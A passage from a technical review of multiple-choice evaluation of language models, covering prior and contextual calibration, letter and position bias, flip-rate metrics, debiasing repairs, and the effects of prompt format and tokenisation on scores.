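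| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues try to explain the exceptions in the last two rows. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons, such as a description of how clouds form, so penalising common phrases penalises correct answers. In HellaSwag, an early language model wrote the wrong endings, and many of these endings are odd whatever passage they follow, so the correction removes the signal that identifies them as wrong.

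They also suggest why dividing by the number of tokens often helps. The usual method of building a vocabulary produces tokens that are roughly equally common, so the number of tokens in a phrase is a crude estimate of how improbable the phrase is in general. Dividing by that number roughly corrects for the phrase's prior probability.

#### Is competition between wordings the cause?

To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a benchmark for choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The original version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so different wordings can't compete for probability.

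The reversal worked well on this example. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely, although both times are equally good reasons for closing. In the reversed version, the log-probability was about −12 for both times.

The overall results are less convincing. If competing wordings were hurting the raw score's performance, it should do better on the reversed questions. It did for four of the eight models, but did no better for one and slightly worse for three, including the largest. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have offset the benefit.

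Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competing wordings could matter on any one question. Add up the probabilities of the listed options and subtract the sum from 1. The result is the most that unlisted synonyms could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, then even giving all of it to the second option would not change the winner:

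1 − Σ_o P(o | q) < P(top option | q) − P(second option | q)

In the syllogism, other tokens have 0.10 of the probability, which is less than the 0.30 gap between "valid" and "invalid". Even if every one of those tokens were a synonym of "invalid", its total would be only 0.40, against 0.60 for "valid". Competing wordings therefore cannot explain why the prior correction reversed the choice. The correction reversed it by removing the model's general lean towards "valid". The test cannot rule out an effect of competing wordings for the chicken, the puppy and the lizard, because their probabilities added up to only 0.0011 and other tokens had the rest.

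### Content-free calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) set out to correct a model's general lean towards one answer. They studied tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and usually put a few solved examples in the prompt. To measure the lean, they replaced the review with the text "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

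Zhao and colleagues then divided each label's probability by the probability the model gave it when the input was "N/A", which was 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative". If a real review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618, or 0.94, and 0.42/0.382, or 1.10, so the answer becomes "Negative". A review now needs a "Positive" probability above 61.8%, rather than 50%, to be labeled positive. The paper calls this contextual calibration, because it resembles zeroing a scale. Calibration more often means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, which this method does not test.

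GPT-3 favored some labels partly because the label words are common. On a test with equal numbers of texts on 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to favor labels that were more common on the web. The same division can correct the probabilities of option letters, though these are also subject to other biases specific to letters.

The correction helped most where uncorrected accuracy was low. On news topics with no examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with eight examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter version improved from 54.0% to 82.0%, but the largest, which already separated the labels well and so had little to gain, slipped from 95.6% to 95.3%.

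### Choosing the neutral prompt

Both methods require the evaluator to find a prompt with no bearing on the answer, but different candidates give different corrections. Zhao and colleagues compared several on the news topics, where accuracy was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the neutral text, 64.5% with "N/A", and 66.5% with an average over "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. The order was different on film reviews, where "the man." gave 79.4%, a random string of letters 79.3% and "N/A" only 74.2%. Zhao and colleagues used the three-way average in all their other experiments because it had done best on the news topics, so test results influenced even this choice.

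Some supposedly neutral texts carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, replacing both sentences with "N/A" biases it towards "entailment", presumably because the two texts are identical and any statement follows from itself. Dividing by the resulting probabilities would penalise "entailment" on every real question.

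There is no agreed standard for longer answers either. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, list an empty string, a start-of-text marker and "Answer:" as possible neutral prompts. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the task description and removed only the story and question.

The choice of neutral prompt can change the corrected answer. Suppose that a different neutral prompt for the syllogism, "This argument is", gives "valid" a probability of 0.06 and "invalid" 0.04. The ratios are then 10 and 7.5, so the corrected answer goes back to "valid". The correction reverses the raw choice only if the neutral prompt favours the leading answer by more than the question does, which here means by more than two to one. A conclusion that the model "really" prefers "invalid" therefore depends on the neutral estimate as much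 as on the model's response to the argument.

### When the prior correction helps

Later tests suggest the correction is most useful for base models that do not see the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models and three post-trained models on science, common-sense and exam questions. When the options were hidden, the prior correction always improved accuracy. When the options were shown, it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, often substantially. These two models also needed to see the options to do well. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options and applying the correction for base models, and showing lettered options without the correction for post-trained models.

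Their results also separate accuracy from the options' combined probability, which the theory of competing wordings had linked. On the exam questions, listing the options without the question raised their combined probability from about zero to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Adding the question then raised accuracy by 12 points and the combined probability by only 3. The list had mostly indicated which wordings were allowed, and the question had helped the models choose among them. For two of the base models, accuracy was highest when the options' combined probability was lowest.

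All these models are several generations old, and evaluators now mostly test post-trained models by their written answers, which need no such correction. Evaluators still use correction for base models. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, assigns each benchmark a rule for scoring answer text. It uses the prior correction for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, divides the answer's score by its number of characters for ARC Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU, and applies no correction for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The assigned rule usually did nearly as well as the best rule for each model and benchmark. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the same rules for these multiple-choice benchmarks, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt.

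### What the corrected score measures

The corrected and raw scores answer different questions. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | q) / P(a) = P(q | a) / P(q)

Since P(q) is the same for every option, ranking options by the ratio on the left is the same as ranking them by P(q | a), the probability of the question given the answer. The raw score is highest for the answer most probable after this question, while the corrected score is highest for the answer that would make this question most probable. The correction therefore removes the advantage of answers that are common in general.

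Dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt is sometimes a mistake. Suppose a model is given a description of a patient with a fever and a cough. It assigns "a cold" a probability of 0.50 and "measles" 0.02, compared with 0.10 and 0.001 after a neutral prompt. The ratios are 5 and 20, so the corrected answer is measles, although the model gave a cold 25 times the probability of measles. A doctor would want the raw ranking, because colds are more common. More generally, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction penalises any answer that is right for many questions.

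The case for correcting is stronger for the syllogism. If half of the arguments in a test are valid, a general lean of four to one towards "valid" carries no information about any particular argument, and removing it shows more clearly how the model responds to each one. But the corrected scores no longer predict what the model will write, because when asked directly about the syllogism, the model will still say "valid" twice as often as "invalid". The corrected scores are also not probabilities, since they are ratios such as 15 or 30 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

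Chizhov and colleagues deleted the passage from HellaSwag questions and had ten models choose an ending anyway. On average, about 68% of the choices stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B answered 62% of questions correctly with the passage and 47% without it, when guessing would give 25%. A high raw score therefore partly reflects how well a model recognises a well-formed ending. The prior correction removes much of that effect, so GPT-3's corrected score of 53.5%, down from 77.2% with per-token scoring, may be a fairer estimate of how much the model used the passage. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) proposes a score designed to measure the shift that the question itself causes.

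### Reporting several scores

Like the scoring procedure, the correction has to be the same for every model in a comparison. In Holtzman and colleagues' results on OpenBookQA, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters leads the 2.7-billion-parameter version by 15 points when prior correction is applied to both. Comparing the smaller model's corrected score of 42.8% with the larger model's uncorrected 33.2% would make the smaller model appear to know more science.

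Evaluators can also choose a correction because it improves results. OpenAI corrected GPT-3's scores for the prior probability of each answer on only three groups of tests, and EleutherAI notes that the company gave no reason except improved performance on those tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the correction helped on only 5 of the 17 datasets OpenAI tried it on.

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code, or at least the full prompts and the details of how the likelihoods were calculated. For answer-text scoring, those details should include the exact neutral prompt. Reporting more than one score takes little extra compute, because the total, per-token and per-byte scores all come from the same run, and the prior correction needs only one extra run per option. An evaluator can register one score as the main result and report the others alongside it.

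Two scores can both give 60% accuracy while choosing different answers on a third of the questions, so it is also worth reporting the share of questions on which every score picks the same option. The choice of correction affects the model's apparent preference only on the remaining questions, including the syllogism. For those, researchers have to state which score they used to infer a preference and why that score suits the question.

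## Answer position and option letters

Answer-letter scoring avoids the problems of length and phrasing because every answer is a single letter, but a model can also favour a particular letter or position in the list. In an invented example, an evaluator shows the syllogism about diamonds with the options "A. valid" and "B. invalid", and the model gives A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.30. The evaluator then swaps the options, so that A stands for "invalid", and the model gives A 0.50 and B 0.42. A is more probable both times, so the model's answer changes from "valid" to "invalid" even though the argument is the same.

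Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and letter bias is a tendency to choose it because of its label. Both are unrelated to how the model handles the premises. In the usual layout, A always comes first and D last, so a model that favours A may be responding to either position or label.

### Letter or position?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In one test, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 30B by 14 points in the original order but trailed it by 3 when the correct answer was always A.

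To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues tested the effects of letters and positions separately. They calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, barely changed it (5.1). Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that letter bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular. But Llama 30B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the benchmarks.

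*Prism-1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Changing the letters but not the order of the options altered 14.0% of Qwen's answers and 9.1% of Gemma's. Moving the options while each kept its letter altered 22.7% and 12.0%, at least as many as an ordinary shuffle did.

The measures differ as well as the models, which may explain part of the disagreement. The standard deviation that Zheng and colleagues used detects only biases that many questions share. If position biases some answers towards the first option and others towards the last, these effects cancel in the average, but each still changes an answer. Letters could therefore affect the standard deviation more than position does, even though position changes more answers.

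Some order effects don't come from a preference for particular letters or positions. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and identified three serious candidates for each. Qwen3-8B gave the other 17 almost no probability when it judged options one at a time, yet rearranging only those 17 changed 15.3% of its answers. Letter and position preferences can't explain these changes, because the three candidates kept their letters and positions. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of answers.

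In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) measured the largest effect option order could have by using the answer key to pick, for each question, the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%, and that of the older InstructGPT from 24.6% to 98.7%. No real test would have the best or worst order for every question, but the range shows how many questions a model can get right or wrong depending on the order.

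Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its two or three leading options and their positions influence which one it chooses. The range in accuracy across orderings was widest where the models made the most errors. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions affected by order. This second result would be more informative alongside the rate for unaffected questions.

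### Flip rate and positional skew

In a more systematic test, the evaluator asks each question under every rotation of its options. For each rotation, the last option moves to the top and the others move down one place, until every option has appeared once at each letter. The evaluator records which option the model chose, not which letter.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from the small model Phi-3-mini. The question was "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A under all four rotations of the options. In the original order A was heat, so an ordinary test would mark the answer correct. In the other three orders A was electrical, solar and light.

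A question flips if the chosen option changes in any rotation, and the flip rate FL is the share of questions that flip. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Ok and colleagues proved that multiplying the flip rate by the positional skew gives the overall spread of letter choices, which many earlier studies had used to measure bias.

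The proof is short. Let K be the number of options, f(r) the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g(r) the same share for flipping questions only. If a question does not flip, the model follows one option through every position, so its answers fall once on each letter, a share of 1/K. All the answers together are a mixture of the two kinds of question:

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

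Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K)

The standard deviation across the letters is

SD(f) = √( (1/K) × Σ_r (f(r) − 1/K)² )

and every deviation contains the same factor FL, so

SD(f) = FL × SD(g)

Here SD(f) is the spread of letter choices and SD(g) is the positional skew.

Suppose two hypothetical models answer questions with four options. Model X flips on 40% of questions and always answers A on those. Its skew is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.433. Model Y flips on 80% of questions but leans towards A less strongly.

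| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Shares of A, B, C, D on flipping questions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.217 |
| Shares of A, B, C, D on all questions | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Spread of letter choices | 0.173 | 0.173 |

The two models choose each letter equally often, so any statistic based only on letter counts is the same for both. But Model X keeps to one option on 60% of the questions, and Model Y does so on only 20%. Model X therefore gives three times as many usable results to an evaluator studying which answers a model prefers.

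Like the preference measure, the calculation needs no answer key. It needs a balanced set of orders, in which each option appears at each letter equally often. With a random set, even a model that never flips can appear to favour a letter. Rotations miss some flips. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% under the four rotations. Because the letter A always comes first under rotation, the skew combines letter bias with position bias.

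Ok and colleagues measured both factors on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, using answer-letter scoring. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Some of that is unavoidable, since a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, which means that

FL ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

With four options, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation in those cases was still −0.88. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order. This supports the uncertainty part of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, though it does not prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

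The skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33) and instead followed letter bias. Changed answers tended to fall on the letters the model had favoured in a separate sample of questions. So a high flip rate mostly indicates that a model cannot separate the leading options, and a high skew indicates that it then tends to choose by letter.

The flip rate and the spread of letter choices can move in opposite directions. Post-trained models usually flipped less than their base models, but the flips that remained were sometimes more lopsided. In about one in six of the comparisons where both changes were clear, the two measures ranked the models in opposite order.

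### How the repairs work

#### Prior correction

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues introduced, assumes that the probability of a letter is a product of two things, the model's bias towards that letter and its belief in the option there:

P(letter i) ∝ bias(letter i) × belief(option at letter i)

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one under every rotation.
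2. For each question, average each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Every option has stood at every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each average and any difference between the letters is bias. Convert the averages back to probabilities that sum to 1.
3. Average these estimates over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its estimated bias, and choose the letter with the highest result.

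With four options and a 5% sample, this takes 1.15 runs per question on average. The division is the same as in contextual calibration, but the estimate comes from real questions, so nobody has to decide whether "N/A" or an empty string is neutral.

For the syllogism, step 2 gives a bias of 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. Dividing by these makes "valid" the answer in both orders. But PriDe would normally use the average bias from other questions. If that average is 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, the scores in the second order are 0.50/0.52 = 0.96 for "invalid" and 0.42/0.48 = 0.88 for "valid". The answer still changes with the order, because the model's bias towards A is larger on this question than on average.

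#### Multiplying an order by its reversal

Another correction is to present the options in one order and then in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities, and choose the option with the largest product. For the syllogism, "valid" gets 0.62 × 0.42, or 0.26, and "invalid" gets 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. The model's preference by this measure is "valid", although it answered A both times.

With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so each option is affected by the biases of both letters in its pair. If the model's bias falls in equal steps from A to D on the log scale, the two pairs have the same total and the bias cancels. If the model prefers the outer letters A and D to the inner ones, reversal does not remove that bias. In the models that Ok and colleagues tested, about half of the letter bias on four-option questions was of this second kind.

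#### Full permutation

Full permutation means running the question with its options in every possible order and averaging each option's probability. This cancels both letter and position bias, but it takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Averaging over only the rotations takes fewer runs, as does a majority vote over a sample of orders. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used a majority vote over ten random orders, InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 64% to 72%, but none of GPT-4's scores rose by more than 2 points.

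Averaging and voting return one answer per question, so their flip rate is always zero and does not measure whether the answers are good. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations made the probability distribution noticeably flatter, so a confidence figure from the averaged distribution is not comparable with one from a single order.

#### Replacing the labels

Zheng and colleagues found that changing the option labels did little to reduce bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. The standard deviation went from 5.5 points to 3.8 with numbers, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in brackets. Removing the labels reduced bias more but usually lowered accuracy, partly because it meant going back to answer-text scoring for open models.

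Sorting the options alphabetically takes even less compute. Every listing then produces the same prompt, so the flip rate is zero, but, as *Prism-1* points out, this only settles the choice by a convention unrelated to the question. Developers who can train the model have a better alternative in fine-tuning it on shuffled options. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model that picks an option without generating text token by token, and about 26% of its multiple-choice answers depended on the order. Fine-tuning it this way worked about as well as voting over roughly four orders, with no extra compute at each use.

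### What the repairs changed

Ok and colleagues compared the repairs on the ten benchmarks with more than two options. With two options, the reverse order is the same as the other rotation, so the product can never flip. Besides flip rate and skew, they measured two practical consequences, placement range and rank reversals. The placement range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when every correct answer is placed at the same letter. Rank reversals are pairs of models whose order by accuracy changes between rotations.

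| Repair | Flip rate | Skew | Placement range (points) | Rank reversals (% of pairs) | Accuracy (points) | Consistently wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The flip rate and skew percentages are geometric means over model-benchmark pairs. "Consistently wrong" is the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

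PriDe and the reversal product give similar results on the placement range, and both lowered the statistic that Zheng and colleagues used from 0.064 to 0.036. But PriDe mostly changed which letters the unstable answers fell on. The share on the model's most favoured letter dropped from 35% to 23%. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but 2.7% started. As with the syllogism, correcting for an average bias adjusts some questions too little and others too much.

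A model's accuracy can differ between two rotations by no more than its flip rate, so two models can swap ranks only if at least one of them flips on some questions. PriDe did not change the flip rate or make the rankings more stable. An evaluator comparing models should therefore prefer the reversal product, which takes twice the compute of a single run, and can apply PriDe first to narrow the placement range further.

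The reversal product made the models consistently wrong on 6.2% more of the questions, yet it also raised accuracy (last two columns). Under the product, 15.9% of questions stopped flipping, and on about two in five of these the models settled on a wrong option. Suppose 16 questions in 100 stop flipping, and that the model used to get 7 of them right in a typical order. It now gets the same 10 right and the same 6 wrong in every order. Accuracy rises by 3 points, while the number of consistently wrong answers rises by 6. The gain in accuracy is small because the model was already getting many of these questions right part of the time.

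For nine in ten of the newly settled errors, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other across the orders before the repair. On about two in five of these questions, it had been wrong in every rotation, moving only between wrong options. The repair therefore reveals preferences that the option order had obscured, but treating stability as a sign of sound reasoning could be badly misleading. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting flip rate, skew and accuracy together.

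These results describe the next-token probabilities of open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Most work on correcting letter bias has the same restriction. Wang and colleagues found that models' written answers often differ from their first-token answers, and note that PriDe and related studies evaluated only the first token.

### Solved examples that favour a letter

A prompt can give a model a letter bias it would not otherwise have. If most of the solved examples in the prompt have the answer C, the model may favor C.

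Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this with 1,000 unanswerable four-option questions made of random words. They picked the "correct" option at random, so a model with no clues should score 25%. They then put five solved examples in the prompt and moved the correct answer to the same letter in the examples and the test question. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B both averaged 95%, and GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning referred openly to the answers in the examples. Gemma 3 27B used the pattern less and averaged 44%.

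*ABCD* reports inconsistent scores for the control condition, in which the answers were not moved. Its text gives around 25%, but its detailed results range from 34% to 99%. If the detailed results are right, placing all the answers at one letter cannot be the whole explanation.

As a remedy, Nowak and colleagues replaced every letter with a dash and told the model to repeat its chosen option in full. A second, small model then matched the reply to the closest option. On the nonsense questions, this brought Gemma 3 27B down to 27%, close to chance, but GPT-OSS-20B still averaged 54%. On five real benchmarks, the method cut the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer to about a third of its former level on average. There was no improvement on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, perhaps because the method does not try to correct position bias.

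It also lowered some scores. GPT-OSS-20B's average on CommonsenseQA fell from 82.7% to 72.3%. In the original arrangement, however, the two formats gave 74.3% and 72.2%. Most of the ten-point fall probably came from losing an advantage that the examples had given the model, so the lower score is the better estimate of what it can do. Written reasoning does not protect against this kind of bias, because a model can also reason about a pattern in the examples.

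### Current models and reasoning models

In early results, reasoning did little to reduce letter bias. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo think step by step, its bias fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and did not fall on ARC.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found a much larger benefit in newer models. They placed the correct answer at A, then B, C and D for every MMLU question, and took the gap between the best and worst accuracy, which is the placement range again. These are some of their results, in percentage points, with the models' extended "thinking" mode turned off:

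| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with five examples | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap for most models. In thinking mode, where the model writes a long chain of thought first, DeepSeek V3.2 was almost equally accurate whichever letter marked the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 already had little bias without thinking mode. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias.

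That is plausible for English questions with a definite answer, because a model that has worked out that the answer is 23,596 only has to find the letter beside it. But the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues tested thinking mode only on the two DeepSeek models, and without solved examples in the prompt, so they did not test whether thinking models would also exploit the kind of pattern that GPT-OSS-20B did. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even though it reasoned step by step. With 1,425 questions at each letter, chance cannot explain a gap that large. Nobody has shown whether thinking mode would close it.

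Their measure compares accuracy between letters, so a small gap does not show that a model gives the same answer whatever the order of the options. The model could change its answer on many questions and still have no gap, as long as it loses as many right answers at one letter as at another. They also scored generated answers, so their results do not show that the letter probabilities behind those answers are unbiased.

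Where a question has no right answer, reasoning may even strengthen position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this bias in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2, while for Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that a choice between two reasonable options gives the model nothing to derive, so its reasoning may justify the option that position already favoured. The result may not carry over to larger models, but a study of preferences should not assume that a chain of thought has removed the effect of order.

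Option order can still affect leading models, including on factual questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, reports that Grok 4's score on one small test varied more when the options were reordered than when the model answered the same version repeatedly. The comparison matters because sampled answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

Ok and colleagues ran the same check on three OpenAI models, asking 535 MMLU questions in each of four rotations of the options and repeating the first rotation. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed its answer more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when it stayed the same (16.8%). Without that same-order baseline, Luna's 34% flip rate over the four rotations would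 suggest a severe order effect.

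## Wording and prompt format

Besides the order of the options, an evaluator chooses the prompt's wording and format. The instruction for the diamond syllogism could be "Decide whether this argument is valid or invalid" or "Is the argument below valid or invalid?", and the prompt could end in "Answer:" or "Response:". These choices may change the model's probabilities even though they don't change the right answer.

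### How a new prompt moves the probabilities

Paraphrasing the question changes the prompt but not the answer tokens that the evaluator scores. In answer-text scoring, rewording the options changes the scored tokens. Holtzman and colleagues, for example, made an answer about 55 times less probable by changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM". In answer-letter scoring, the evaluator still reads the probabilities of A and B, so rewording the options changes only the prompt.

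Format changes alter spacing, capitalization, separators such as colons, or instructions about how to reply. They can have a large effect because they influence what kind of token comes next. After "Answer:", the next token is likely to be an option letter. If the instructions ask for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", the next token will probably be "I", which leaves less probability for the letters.

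Changes in wording are hard to separate from changes in answer format. Replacing "Is the argument valid or invalid?" with "Does the conclusion follow?" also changes the possible answers to "yes" and "no", which have their own prior probabilities.

A change of prompt affects the model's choice only if it affects the options unequally. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers option a to option b, and let Δa and Δb be the changes in their log-probabilities. The new margin is

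m + Δa − Δb

so the choice switches only if b gains more than m relative to a. For the syllogism, m is 0.69. A new prompt that halves the probabilities of both "valid" and "invalid" leaves the choice alone, while one that makes "invalid" more than twice as probable relative to "valid" reverses it.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined why equivalent prompts shift log-probabilities at all. At each layer, the network represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. For two similar prompts, a first-order approximation limits the change in an answer's log-probability:

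|Δ log P(answer)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two prompts' representations. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu used for comparison, the middle layers moved the representations of same-class images closer together. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

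A large shift is possible when the limit is high, but it may not occur, so Liu and Chu also forced the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced the models' sensitivity. They found that the template around a question usually influenced the logits more than the question did, though their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Much of that influence may be harmless, since a shift shared by all the options cancels out.

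### The space before the answer letter

A single space is the smallest format change with a well-documented effect. Most tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, attach the space in "Answer: D" to the letter, and Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and " D". An evaluator can end the prompt with the space and read the probability of "D", or end it at the colon and read the probability of " D". Published studies and standard evaluation programs use both methods.

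*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 open models. These are some of the results on MMLU without solved examples:

| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space joined to letter | Calibration error, space in prompt | Calibration error, space joined to letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
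| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Tokenizing the space together with the answer letter raised accuracy for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell for 12 models. The change also moved the top rank from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

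For the strongest models, the gains on five other benchmarks were usually larger than these MMLU figures might suggest. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on one of them, identified as HellaSwag in the paper's text but as TruthfulQA in its detailed results.

The argument for reading "D" is that the model has just seen this token in the list of options, where the letters have no space before them. The argument for reading " D" is that it follows the way the tokeniser would normally divide the finished text. The results favour normal tokenisation over matching the list. Putting a space before each letter in the option list, so that " D" matched the list and "D" did not, slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy for " D" and slightly raised it for "D". This is probably because a lone space followed by a letter is rare in training text.

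Numbered options serve as a check because Llama's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit, so the two conventions produce the same tokens. Accuracy was 62.2% with both. Chain of thought also reduced the effect on accuracy to half a point, which was not statistically significant, although calibration error still fell from 6.4 to 3.8.

*Mind the Gap* recommends tokenising the space together with the answer letter that follows it. An evaluator can find the right token for any model by tokenising the prompt with an answer attached and looking at the last token. Other format choices can matter more. Listing the options before the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 16 points, whether or not the space was joined to the letter.

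### How large is the effect of format?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying the capitalization of field names, the separators after the names, the spacing between fields and the numbering style. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instructions and solved examples fixed. For each task, they measured the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across those formats.

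The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 points for the Llama 2 and Falcon models, and some spreads exceeded 70. In one task, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with the fields labelled "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Since guessing would give 25%, the colons had probably pushed the model towards a label that was seldom right. When two features of the format were changed in turn, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, as chance would predict, so changing features one at a time did not reliably lead from bad formats to good ones.

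Prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

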